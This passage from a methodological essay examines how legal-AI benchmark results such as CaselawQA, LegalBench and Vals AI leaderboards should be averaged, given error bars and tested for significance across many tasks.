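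For some variables, Songer's database gives an intercoder agreement rate, which is how often two annotators gave the same label to the same case. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare nine of these rates with Lawma 8B's accuracy after undoing the cut. The last column adds the constant classifier's score, calculated with the formula above.

| Variable | What it records | Coders agree | Lawma 8B | Constant classifier |
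|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEIGHTEV | Whether the court's view of the evidence favoured the appellant | 76% | 78.7% | 78% |
| PROCEDUR | Whether its reading of procedural rules or case law did | 78% | 75.2% | 55% |
| ORIGIN | Type of court that first decided the case | 83.2% | 80.1% | 65% |
| DIRECT2 | Liberal or conservative outcome, second issue | 85.6% | 67.5% | 50% or less |
| DIRECT1 | Liberal or conservative outcome, first issue | 94% | 80.5% | 50% or less |
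| TREAT | What the court did with the decision below | 95.2% | 91.1% | 58% |
| GENISS | General area of law | 97.6% | 93.2% | 54% |
| CIRCUIT | Which circuit decided the case | 100% | 93.2% | 50% or less |
| COMMENT | Whether an agency allowed proper comment | 100% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

In theory, a model can score higher than the coders' agreement rate, though the researchers call that rate "a natural upper bound on model performance" because a model can't be expected to predict an uncertain label. On WEIGHTEV, Lawma matched the labels 78.7% of the time, while the coders matched each other only 76% of the time, but a gap this small could be chance.

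If two coders answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 86% of the time, both are right in 74% of cases (0.86 × 0.86) and both are wrong in 2% (0.14 × 0.14), so they agree in 76%. If one coder's answers are used as the labels, a perfect model matches the label whenever that coder was right. The ceiling is therefore 86%, ten points higher than the agreement rate.

If there are two possible answers and each coder is right with probability q, two coders agree with probability A = q² + (1 − q)². Solving for q gives a ceiling of (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2, as long as the coders are right more often than not. An agreement rate of 94% implies a ceiling of about 97%. With more than two possible answers, coders who are both wrong are less likely to choose the same answer, so the ceiling moves closer to √A. For 76% agreement, this raises the ceiling from about 86% to at most 87%.

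The assumption that coders make their mistakes independently matters more. Coders trained together may misread a rule in the same way and agree on wrong labels. A model that followed the codebook perfectly could then score below the agreement rate. A model fine-tuned on those labels could learn the shared mistake and score higher than the one that followed the codebook. So the true ceiling could be above or below the agreement rate, and we can't tell which from the table alone.

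The agreement rate is more useful as a measure of human performance. If a model matches the labels as often as a second coder does, a scholar could probably use it in that coder's place. By this standard Lawma is close on PROCEDUR and ORIGIN, but 18 points short on DIRECT2 and 13.5 short on DIRECT1. Both DIRECT tasks depend on conventions about what counts as liberal. Lawma is also about 7 points short on CIRCUIT, where people never disagree, perhaps because some opinions don't name the circuit in the text the model receives.

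WEIGHTEV shows why the floor and the human rate should be reported together. The constant classifier would match 78% of the labels, slightly more than a second trained coder did, if the coders' sample had a similar mix of cases. Lawma scored 77.2% after the cut, when the floor was 50%, so it has learned something about this variable. But a scholar who used it to label every case would be only about one point more accurate than one who gave every case the same label. I would not count WEIGHTEV as a task on which Lawma has reached human level, even though its score is above the human one.

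### Wrong labels

Label errors also make models look more alike. Suppose a share e of the labels on a yes-or-no task are wrong at random. A model's answer is marked correct when the answer and the label are both right or both wrong, so a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e. The measured gap between two models is then the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2e). If 14% of the labels are wrong, a ten-point lead shrinks to about seven points.

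Random errors like these shrink one model's lead over another but reverse it only by chance. Consistent errors can reverse it because a model fine-tuned on the same coders' labels learns to repeat their errors, while a model given only the written instructions does not. This would favour Lawma over the commercial models, though nobody has measured by how much.

Professional legal editors also disagree about how later cases treat earlier ones. Paxton AI quotes a study of 357 pairs of cases in which at least one of three commercial citators reported that the later case treated the earlier one negatively. All three reported negative treatment in only 53 pairs, or 15%. The study left out pairs in which all three found nothing negative, so the 15% understates how often the citators agree. Even so, a benchmark that took its labels from one citator would mark many of the other two citators' answers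 wrong.

The best way to check the labels is to have lawyers relabel a random sample of test items without seeing the existing labels. Reviewing only the items where a strong model's answer differs from the label takes less work, but it misses items where the model gives the same wrong answer as the label.

### Memorised cases

A model can also score well because it has seen the cases before. Both court databases, the opinions and the Lawma task files are public. CaselawQA's split keeps test cases out of Lawma's fine-tuning data, but it can't keep them out of the web text used to train general-purpose models, including the Llama model that Lawma is built on. Guha, Zhang and colleagues warn that benchmarks have become unusable in this way after their data was posted online.

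If a model has read about the Supreme Court opinions it is tested on, its score could overstate how well it will label decisions that no one has written about yet. This should matter to someone who plans to use the model on next year's decisions, but it may not matter to a political scientist who wants to label old opinions.

There is little direct evidence for these tasks. *Large-language memorization during the classification of United States Supreme Court Cases* (Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski, 2025) reports that a DeepSeek model sorted opinions into 15 areas of law with 82.4% accuracy, against 79.3% for a much smaller legal model. With 279 narrower categories, the two scored 62.0% and 62.4%. Despite its title, the paper compares models and training methods. It doesn't compare cases a model has seen with cases it hasn't, so it doesn't show that memory produced the DeepSeek model's lead.

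Researchers could give a model only the name of a case and ask for the label. If it beats the constant classifier without the opinion, it is using memory or clues in the name. They could also test it on decisions published after its training ended, but the Supreme Court decides fewer than 100 cases a year, so a score of 80% on a full year's cases would have a margin of error of at least eight points.

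### When a benchmark stops being useful

Vals AI's *CaseLaw v2* largely avoids the memorisation problem because its questions are private and cover Canadian court decisions from after the models' training. For example, models had to pick which of several cases was the most relevant precedent for a given situation. Vals AI made this version harder because models were scoring almost 90% on the first one.

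By May 2026 Vals AI had also retired CaseLaw v2, on the grounds that performance had "saturated", meaning that newer models were no longer improving much on it. The top score was only 79.31%, from Grok 4.3, followed by GPT 5.1 with 73.42%. On the same page the company writes that there is still "significant room for improvement", which is hard to reconcile with saturation unless something other than the models was limiting the scores.

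Faulty or disputed reference answers could keep scores down. If a fifth of them were wrong or incomplete, a perfect model would score about 80%. The grading could also be too strict or inconsistent. Vals AI marks the answers with a language model, which it replaced in November 2025. The models may also have found the remaining questions too hard. Vals AI noted that they often picked out only part of the relevant passage and relied on general knowledge when they should have used the documents.

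The test set is also small, at 104 items. A score of 79% has a margin of error of about eight points, so Grok 4.3's six-point lead could be due to chance. In February 2026, Vals AI began running the test several times to reduce error. Repeated runs average out inconsistency in a model's answers, but they don't reduce the error that comes from which 104 questions were chosen. Vals AI doesn't report how often lawyers agree on the answers, so outsiders can't tell whether the missing 21 points reflect the best model's mistakes or flaws in the test.

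## Combining task scores into one number

Researchers usually average a model's task scores and report the result, often because they have little choice. A leaderboard has to rank models, and testing ten models on LegalBench produces 1,620 task scores, far more than a conference paper has room for. A law firm choosing between the ten would probably also prefer one number per model.

An average also costs much less to measure than the individual task scores it combines. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put the cost of running the full 143,635-item CaselawQA test at 14 times that of the 10,000-item version. For a model with 78% accuracy, the smaller test measures the overall score to within about 0.8 points, and the full test to within about 0.2. That added precision hardly matters when comparing Lawma 8B, at 87%, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 78%.

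The extra money mostly goes toward more precise scores on individual tasks. In the cheaper test, a score of 78% on an appeals task of average size has a margin of error of about 17 points. The margin falls to 3.5 points with about 550 items, the average per task in the full test.

A fixed average also limits cherry-picking. A developer can nearly always find a few of the 162 tasks on which its model ranks first, but it can't choose the overall score if the benchmark's builders set the averaging rule in advance.

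Some users need an average. A legal helpline doesn't know what the next caller will ask, so it needs to know what share of all questions a model will get right. An aggregate score estimates this well if its weights match the mix of questions callers ask. In practice, the weights usually come from something else, such as how many items each contributor supplied.

### Averaging by item, by task or by category

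Suppose a suite has K tasks, and that task k has nₖ items, of which a model gets a share aₖ right. The three most common averages are:

item average = Σ nₖaₖ / Σ nₖ

task average = Σ aₖ / K

category average = Σ (task average within each category) / number of categories

The item average, also called the micro-average, is the share of all items that the model gets right, so large tasks count for more. The task average, or macro-average, counts every task equally. The category average counts every group of tasks equally, however many tasks the group contains.

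Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the item average for their main results. They compare a court database to a large table with a row for each case and a column for each variable, and the item average is the share of cells that the model fills in correctly. It is the right measure for a scholar who wants to fill in the whole table. But their largest task counts several hundred times as much as their smallest, so a scholar who needs only a variable from one of the small tasks learns almost nothing from the item average.

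The choice of average matters a lot for LegalBench. The test files that Guha and colleagues released contain 89,485 items, and the table shows how much weight each type of reasoning gets under each average.

| Type of reasoning | Tasks | Items | Item average | Task average | Category average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 118 | 59,611 | 67% | 73% | 20% |
| Issue-spotting | 17 | 11,599 | 13% | 10% | 20% |
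| Recalling a rule | 5 | 9,809 | 11% | 3% | 20% |
| Rhetoric | 10 | 6,239 | 7% | 6% | 20% |
| Conclusion | 12 | 2,227 | 2% | 7% | 20% |

Rule tasks count for 11% of the item average, mainly because of one task with 9,306 yes-or-no questions about citizenship requirements in different countries. That task makes up 10% of the item average, about four times as much as all 12 conclusion tasks together.

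The category average has the opposite problem. Each of the five rule tasks counts for 4% of it, while each interpretation task counts for 0.17%. Rule QA, a task with 50 open questions about legal rules, therefore has as much influence as 24 contract-clause tasks.

These weights can change which model ranks first. Here are two invented models, each assumed for simplicity to score the same on every task of a given type.

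| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 86% | 84% |
| Recalling a rule | 70% | 85% |
| Issue-spotting | 90% | 90% |
| Rhetoric | 80% | 80% |
| Conclusion | 90% | 90% |
| **Item average** | 84.4% | **84.8%** |
| **Task average** | **85.9%** | 84.9% |
| **Category average** | 83.2% | **85.8%** |

Model A wins by a point if every task counts equally, but Model B wins under the other two rules, so either developer could truthfully claim to have the better model on LegalBench. Model B's narrow lead on the item average depends almost entirely on the citizenship questions.

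How benchmarks are weighted can change which model ranks first. The overall average in *Thomson* is a plain mean of 24 benchmarks, ten of them legal, and GPT-5.4 beats Claude Sonnet 5 by 76.5% to 75.7%. If each of the five domains the paper sorts them into counts equally, Sonnet 5 wins by 77.6% to 75.7%, largely because journalism has only one benchmark and GPT-5.4 did badly on it.

The choice between averaging over items and averaging over tasks matters even for LexGLUE, which has only seven datasets. Based on the test sizes Chalkidis and colleagues give, the dataset of contract provisions would make up 42% of an item average but 14% of a task average. The two human rights datasets together would make up 8% of an item average and 29% of a task average, although both use cases from the same court.

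Which of the three averages is best depends on the purpose. The task average makes sense if each task is a separate job that somebody might want done and the number of items per task reflects only how the researchers collected them. The category average suits a reader who cares equally about each type of reasoning, but it depends heavily on a few small tasks. A firm that knows its own mix of work could instead set its own weights if the researchers have published the task scores.

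### Geometric means, harmonic means and win rates

In all three averages, a very good score on one task can make up for a very bad score on another. Someone who needs a model to be acceptable at everything may not want that. The geometric and harmonic means give low scores more influence:

geometric mean = (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₖ)^(1/K), over all K tasks

harmonic mean = K / Σ (1/aₖ)

Of two more invented models, one scores 90% and 40% on two tasks, and the other scores 66% and 62%. The first has the higher ordinary mean, 65% against 64%, but the second has the higher geometric mean, 64% against 60%, and the higher harmonic mean, 64% against 55%. Chalkidis and colleagues report all three means for LexGLUE.

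However, a low score doesn't always mean that a model is weak. Random guessing gets about half of a set of yes-or-no questions right, but only about 1% if there are 100 equally common answers, as there could be for LexGLUE's contract provisions. The geometric and harmonic means therefore tend to give extra weight to tasks with many possible answers. One remedy is to rescale each score before averaging, as (score − floor) / (100% − floor), where the floor is the score expected from random guessing. A score of 75% becomes 50% on a task with a floor of 50%, and 69% on a task with a floor of 20%.

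A model's mean win rate is the share of other models it beats on each task, averaged over the tasks, with a tie counting as half a win. It ignores the size of the gaps between models, so tasks with very different scales count equally. Gordienko and colleagues found rankings of this kind much harder to rig than plain averages.

However, a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the table. On the ten legal benchmarks in *Thomson*, GLM 5.2 wins 67% of its comparisons with the other nine models and Claude Opus 4.8 wins 64%. Removing two of the weaker models, Qwen3.5 (which Thomson's developers started from) and its variant Snowdon, puts Opus 4.8 ahead by 58.6% to 57.9%, although neither model's scores have changed. GLM 5.2 had beaten both removed models on every benchmark, so it loses more wins than Opus 4.8 does.

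A developer who chooses which competitors to include can therefore affect the ranking, even unintentionally. The win rate also counts a 0.1-point lead the same as a 30-point lead. Opus 4.8 has a slightly higher plain average than GLM 5.2 (78.3% against 78.1%) but a lower win rate, partly because its large leads count no more than small ones.

### Reading the Vals AI leaderboard

Vals AI publicly ranks models on LegalBench. On 1 October 2026, its *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56%, Claude Fable 5.1 second with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon third with 88.30%. By 13 October the list had grown to 151 models, with the same three at the top.

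Vals AI doesn't state on the leaderboard how it averages scores, or how many tasks and items it runs. Running the whole suite on 151 models would take some adaptation, because some tasks call for manual grading. *Task organization*, a guide from Hazy Research, the Stanford lab that hosts LegalBench, provides a manual gradebook for Rule QA and the tasks in which a model explains how a rule applies, since a program can't grade those answers by simply matching them to a label. Vals AI prints sample answers from Rule QA, so it does use that task, but it doesn't say how it grades the answers.

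Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports an error margin of ±0.33 points for Fable 5, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives ±0.42 for the newer model. Vals AI says these margins are standard errors, which measure how much a score would typically vary if the test had used a different sample of similar questions. A 95% margin of error is about twice as wide.

If each answer is simply right or wrong and the score is a plain item average, the standard error depends only on the accuracy p and the number of items n:

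standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With all 89,485 items, the standard error would be about 0.11 points for both models. A standard error of 0.33 would mean about 9,300 items, and 0.42 would mean about 5,800. Vals AI therefore can't have simply averaged right-or-wrong scores over the same set of items for both models. It may have used different numbers of items, given partial credit, repeated the test or combined parts of the suite with weights.

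For benchmarks with several parts, Vals AI combines the standard errors of the parts, where part k has weight wₖ and standard error SEₖ:

overall standard error = √(Σ wₖ² × SEₖ²) / Σ wₖ

Under this rule, two models with the same overall score can have different margins, because the margin depends on which tasks they make mistakes on. A small task with a large weight also adds a lot of uncertainty. In a category average, Rule QA alone would contribute about 0.23 points to the standard error for a model that answered 80% of its questions correctly.

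In an older version of the leaderboard, *LegalBench Benchmark* from April 2025, Vals AI wrote that much of the improvement in OpenAI's o1 came from rule tasks, including a score of 98% on Rule QA. A ten-point gain on rule tasks would add 2 points to a category average, 1.1 to an item average and 0.3 to a task average. This clue and the previous one fit a category average, but they don't prove that Vals AI uses one.

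### Are the two leaders different?

Fable 5 is 0.05 points ahead of Fable 5.1, which came out almost three months later. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.33² + 0.42²), or about 0.53 points. The 95% margin of error would then be about one point either way, roughly 20 times the gap, so the ranks alone would not be good evidence that the newer model is worse at law.

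Vals AI could get a smaller margin by comparing the two models question by question. If both answered the same questions, some of the error would cancel out, because a set of unusually hard questions would lower both scores. But the standard error of the gap between two scores can't be smaller than the difference between their standard errors, which is 0.09 points here. Even at that minimum, the 95% margin would be about 0.18 points, so the leaders can't be told apart on these figures.

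If Vals AI uses a category average over the full set of tasks, each Rule QA answer is worth 0.08 points, and Fable 5.1 would have ranked first with one more correct answer on that task.

The gap between first and fourth place is 1.16 points, about the smallest this test could reliably detect if the fourth model's margin is similar. Even that would apply only to questions like these, and a claim about legal work in general needs a much wider margin, as the calculation about task families showed. Vals AI also warns that its errors for tests run once leave out variation between prompts, settings and repeated answers from the same model.

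Some scores on Vals AI's leaderboard have also changed by more than these margins since April 2025. At that time, DeepSeek V3 (the March 2025 version) scored 79.9% and GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) scored 79.8%. The current leaderboard lists the same two versions at 77.73% and 82.21%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking rose from 79.3% to 82.52%, while Gemini 1.0 Pro fell from 73.4% to 70.25%. Vals AI gives no reason for the changes, which could come from new averaging weights, new prompts, different items or different grading. Scores from different versions of the leaderboard are therefore not reliably comparable.

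LegalBench scores from different testers aren't interchangeable either. All five models below score 1.2 to 3.7 points higher on the Vals AI leaderboard than in *Thomson*.

| Model | LegalBench in *Thomson* | LegalBench at Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 86.21% |
| GLM 5.2 | 82.9% | 84.07% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 86.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.8% | 83.57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.4% | 83.92% |

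GLM 5.2 is slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 in *Thomson* but two points behind it in the Vals AI results. This may be partly because Vals AI ran GPT-5.4 at a very high reasoning setting. The Thomson model scored 82.3% in its developers' own test, and adding that figure to the Vals AI table would probably make the model look weaker than it is.

### What one number hides

The best-known criticism of aggregate scores is *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a 2023 article in *Science* by Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues. They argued that aggregate scores make it hard to predict how a system will do in a particular situation, and that researchers rarely release the item-by-item results that would let others find out. One of their examples is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall but got about a third of darker-skinned women wrong. They wanted researchers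 to break results down by the features that matter and to publish the result for every test item.

Guha and colleagues made a related argument for law in the same year. Researchers disagree about how best to specialise a model for legal work, and detailed scores show which abilities a change in training improved. A single average might not change if a model got better at contracts and worse at court opinions.

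Vals AI's results support the criticism. In the notes to its leaderboard of 1 October, Vals AI called LegalBench largely saturated "as a single number", because the top models all score around 88%. The best models get about 92% on issue-spotting and conclusions, but no model gets more than 84% on rhetoric. A firm that wants a model to analyse the arguments in court opinions would learn more from the rhetoric scores than from the overall ranking.

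Averages can also hide a difference between specialised and general products. When Vals AI compared AI products built for lawyers with a general one, the legal products got 78% to 81% of their answers right and the general product got 80%. Yet on five types of question, the general product was more accurate than the legal products were on average.

Sometimes a low score has little to do with law. Vals AI found that Google's software often blocked Gemini's answers in the Learned Hands tasks, which use posts from people with legal problems, because it classed the content as unsafe. Vals AI counted each blocked answer as a failure. Those 16 tasks make up 12% of LegalBench's item average, 10% of its task average and 19% of its category average, so how much the blocked answers lowered Gemini's overall score depended on the averaging rule. A reader who saw only the total couldn't distinguish a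 blocked answer from a legal mistake, though someone using Gemini through the same software would also have gone without those answers.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that three underlying dimensions, the largest being general ability, explained about 97% of the variation in many models' scores on standard general benchmarks. If the same were true of legal tasks, publishing 162 separate scores would add little to publishing three or four. But they compared models with a very wide range of ability, which increases the share of the variation that general ability explains. The *Thomson* results showed that the strongest model on LegalBench can be the weakest on long agent tasks, so an average of the two scores would mislead buyers who need only one of those skills.

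The proposal to publish every result also conflicts with keeping test questions secret. Vals AI keeps most of its own test sets private so that developers can't train on them, and releasing models' full answers could reveal the questions. For each question, Vals AI could still publish an anonymous ID, the category, and whether each model answered correctly. Other people could then apply their own weights and compare two models question by question. There is less reason to withhold anything for LegalBench, because its questions and answers have been public since 2023.

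## Reading results task by task

A model's task scores can vary so much that few are close to its average. Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, averaged 71% on CaselawQA but was not significantly better than the constant classifier on 88 of the 260 tasks (34%). Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues charted its task scores, which have a long tail of very low values.

The specialised Lawma 8B averaged 87%, and most of its task scores were between 75% and 95%, but the researchers say it still performs poorly on a substantial number of tasks.

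The 88 tasks probably include some that the model is bad at and some with too few items to tell. If a model gets 52% of 500 items right on a task with a floor of 50%, its true accuracy is very likely below 57%, and nobody should use the model for that variable. If it gets 6 out of 10 right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. Neither result is significantly better than the floor, so it would help to know how many of the 88 tasks are of each kind.

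### Sorting the differences

One way to compare two models task by task is to subtract one model's score from the other's on every task and sort the differences. The first version of the Lawma paper, from 2024, charts these differences for Lawma 8B and GPT-4, with one bar per task. Lawma was ahead on about 95% of the 260 tasks (roughly 247), and its average lead was 17.3 points. The win count rules out a 52-point lead on a third of the tasks and ties on the rest, which would give the same average.

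The next step is to look at the 13 or so tasks on which GPT-4 matched or beat Lawma. A scholar who needs a variable from one of these tasks shouldn't choose Lawma because of its average. Some of these results may be due to chance, especially on tasks with few items. If several of the tasks come from the same family, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as a confusing set of answer options. Reading twenty or so of the items that Lawma got wrong would often show which explanation is right.

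The 2025 revision compares Lawma with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, on ten tasks the researchers considered particularly relevant to legal scholars. Lawma, which had trained on these tasks, did better on seven and matched Claude on three. Its largest lead was 30 points, on classifying the lower court's ruling as liberal or conservative, where Claude did no better than the constant classifier. Lawma also led by 20 points on identifying where an appeals case began.

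"Matched" does not mean "equally good". In a related experiment on the same ten tasks, the researchers ran Claude on only 100 items per task because of the cost. A score of 78% on 100 items has a margin of error of about 8 points, which is enough to hide a difference that a scholar would care about.

A simple win count also treats a lead of one item the same as a lead of 30 points. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests how well models handle individual characters in text, counts wins, losses and undecided results separately. Across 18 combinations of task and prompt, Qwen3.6-27B did significantly better than Gemma4-31B on five and significantly worse on three, with no significant difference on the other ten. A count that ignored significance would have recorded those ten as wins or losses too.

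### Similar averages with different spreads

Two systems can have almost the same average score but differ a lot in consistency. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems on exam cases in German law. Each case calls for a written opinion that sets out the elements of a legal rule and applies them to the facts one by one. A language model graded the opinions out of 100, with 50 as the pass mark. BenGER calls each exam case a task, so the spread in scores here is between cases, not between types of question.

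The table shows two pairs of systems on 15 new cases. The standard deviations are estimates from the published margins of error (margin × √15 / 1.96).

| System | Average | Margin of error | Standard deviation across cases | Cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3 | ±8.3 | 16 | 14 of 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | ±4.9 | 10 | 15 of 15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 42.4 | ±7.6 | 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.9 | ±4.3 | 8 | 3 of 15 |

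GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower average than Gemini 3.1 Pro but passed every case, so someone who mainly wants to avoid a failing answer might reasonably prefer it. Both Qwen models usually fail, but the more erratic one could be preferable because it passed one more case.

However, 15 cases are too few to measure consistency well. If Gemini and GPT-5.4 were equally consistent, a difference in spread this large would turn up roughly one time in 20, and this pair is in the table because it stands out. Each system wrote only one answer per case, so the spread includes luck as well as the difficulty of the cases. Grading also adds noise. When three people marked the same answer, their highest and lowest marks were 24 points apart on average.

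Nagl and colleagues write that the top closed systems vary less from case to case than the mid-tier and smaller open ones, but their intervals don't fit this well. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the widest interval of the 12 systems, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model, has the narrowest.

### The margin of error on one task

The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy of p on n items is 1.96 standard errors, or 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n). At 80% accuracy, this is about 8 points on 95 items and 11 points on 50. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that researchers publish the standard error and the number of questions next to every score. Few tables of per-task results include both yet, although they matter most there because the samples are smallest.

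The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated benchmarks where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with fewer items. They add that a large benchmark has the same problem if its results are broken down into small tasks, because each task then needs its own interval.

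They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p × (1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Suppose Lawma's 91.7% on COMMENT, the task about agencies and public comment, came from 11 right answers out of 12. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a range of 76% to 107%, but accuracy can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 65% to 99%. If a model gets 5 out of 5 right, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100%.

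For a score of 80% on 50 items, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval of 69% to 91% and the Wilson method gives 67% to 89%, so the choice makes little difference. It matters more for very small tasks and for scores near 0% or 100%, and CaselawQA has both. Since the Wilson interval takes one line of code, there is little reason to use the normal approximation.

### Comparing two models on the same items

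When two models have answered the same questions, comparing them item by item is more precise than comparing their separate scores. Miller calls this gain "free" because it needs no extra data.

McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two models on right-or-wrong answers. It looks only at items that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models were equally good, each of those items would be like a coin toss. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses the exact version of the test, which calculates how often fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the real one. That probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 5%.

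Here are two invented comparisons on 100 court opinions. In both, Model A scores 83% and Model B scores 73%.

| Opinions | First comparison | Second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 70 | 58 |
| Only A right | 13 | 25 |
| Only B right | 3 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 14 | 2 |
| **p-value** | **0.02** | **0.15** |

In the first comparison, the models disagree on 16 opinions and A is right on 13 of them, which would be unusual if the two models were equally accurate. In the second, they disagree on 40 and A is right on 25, which would not be so unusual. If we ignored the pairing, the ten-point lead would have a margin of error of about 11 points in both comparisons, and we would miss the difference between the models in the first.

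This test requires each model's result on each item. Published accuracies are not enough, because the same two scores are consistent with both columns. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) sets a good example by releasing the raw scores of all 19 models on every test item.

Some tasks are also too small for McNemar's test to find a significant difference between two models. Five disagreements that all favour the same model give a p-value of 0.06, and six give 0.03, so a difference can't be significant at the 0.05 level unless the models disagree on at least six items. The smallest CaselawQA tasks probably have only about five test items each, which would be too few.

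Researchers can work out in advance how large a gap a task is able to reveal. Miller's formula for the number of items is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the true gap and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on an item. For right-or-wrong answers, V = d − δ², where d is the share of items on which exactly one model is right. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point gap requires 969 questions.

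If d is 30%, a task with 550 items, the average in the full CaselawQA test, can reliably detect a gap of about 6.5 points. An appeals task in the smaller test has about 22 items and can reliably detect only gaps of about 28 points or more. Lawma's average lead over GPT-4 was 17 points, so the smaller test would miss many real differences of that size.

### Testing 260 tasks at once

At a 5% threshold, about one test in 20 gives a false positive when there is no real difference. If two models were equally good at all 260 tasks, we would still expect about 13 significant differences. A developer could list the half that favoured its own model as areas of strength.

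Thirteen false alarms is close to an upper limit for McNemar's test, which gives fewer when there are few disagreements. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) compared how well four models answered exam questions when told to take on different personas, such as a man or a woman. A 5% threshold allows for up to 36 false alarms in its 720 McNemar tests, but only five differences were significant, and two remained so after correction for the number of tests.

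The paper used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With 260 tasks, a difference would need an original p-value below 0.0002. That would take at least 14 disagreements between the models, even if every one favoured the same model. The correction makes even one false alarm in the table unlikely, but it also discards many real differences.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the average share of false alarms among the reported differences instead of trying to prevent all false alarms. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no bigger than its rank × 0.05 / 260. That difference and every difference with a smaller p-value count as significant. For example, if the hundredth smallest p-value is below 0.019, at least 100 differences pass, of which about five might be false. *Towards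 Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) used this method and found no significant difference between models with nearly equal scores.

For a table of 260 tasks, controlling the false discovery rate is usually a better choice than the Bonferroni correction, because a reader looking for a model's strengths and weaknesses can tolerate a few mistakes among a hundred findings. Bonferroni makes more sense if one false claim could have serious consequences, for instance if a court were going to adopt a tool because of its result on a single task.

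The number of tests to correct for depends on the question. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* corrected within each group of personas rather than across all 720 tests, because it made no comparisons between groups. A scholar who wants to know whether Lawma is better at one variable, and chose that variable before seeing any results, has run one test and needs no correction.

### Testing the win count

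A sign test can check whether one model wins more tasks than chance would explain. It drops ties and treats each remaining task as a coin toss. Two equally good models would each win about 130 of the 260 tasks, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 16. Lawma's roughly 247 wins over GPT-4 are far outside this range.

Its seven wins and three ties against Claude are weaker evidence. Leaving out the ties, seven wins out of seven have a p-value of 0.016. But the researchers chose the ten tasks in five pairs, and the two tasks in most pairs cover similar ideas, such as the direction of the decision in each court. If each pair counts as one result, even five wins out of five would have a p-value of 0.06.

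The same problem affects the larger count, since 68 of the CaselawQA tasks repeat the same questions for different litigants. If the suite were equivalent to 15 independent tasks, 14 wins would still have a p-value of 0.001. If it were equivalent to only four, our low estimate, which treats each court database as one family, four wins out of four would have a p-value of 0.125. The sign test is therefore convincing evidence that Lawma would win on other questions about these opinions, but not that it would win on legal annotation in general.

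When tasks use the same opinions, their scores also tend to be high or low together by chance. The full CaselawQA test asks 143,635 questions about only around 5,000 opinions, or roughly 29 per opinion, so an unusually clear opinion makes many questions easier at once. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of such overlap on two benchmarks outside law. When 100 maths problems came from 10 templates instead of 100, the standard deviation of a model's score rose from 2.7 points to 9.2, and the usual 95% intervals contained the model's true score only 51% of the time.

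The standard correction for questions that share a source multiplies the margin of error by √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ), where m is the number of questions per source and ρ is the correlation between their results. Qiu found a correlation of about 0.74 for the maths templates but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. Nobody seems to have published a figure for court opinions. With 29 questions per opinion, a correlation of 0.04 would raise the margin of error on a CaselawQA average from 0.2 points to 0.3, and a correlation of 0.74 would raise it to about 1. Lawma's nine-point lead over Claude is much larger than either margin.

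An individual task has only one question about each opinion, so its margin of error needs no such correction. But chance can raise or lower the scores on all the tasks together. Although the expected number of false alarms in 260 tests is still at most 13, one benchmark run might have almost none and another might have 40.

### Cherry-picking and over-reading noise

The main objection to publishing per-task results is that people will misuse them. Developers can highlight only the tasks on which their models did well, which is harder to do with a fixed average, and honest readers will mistake noise for patterns.

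Chance alone can produce large gaps between two models on individual tasks. Suppose two models each answer 50 items on each of 260 tasks, both have a true accuracy of 80% on every task, and they make their mistakes independently. The gap between their scores on a task then has a standard deviation of 8 points, and each model will very probably lead by 20 points or more on at least one task. A chart of the gaps in order of size would slope smoothly from the tasks where one model leads most to those where the other does, and a reader could easily think of a plausible reason why one seemed better at criminal appeals and the other at tax. Before interpreting such a chart, a reader should ask what it would look like if the models were equally good.

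Intervals and corrected tests deal with much of this problem, but only if the developer reports all the tasks. A reader who sees three significant wins in a press release can't tell whether they came from three tests or 260.

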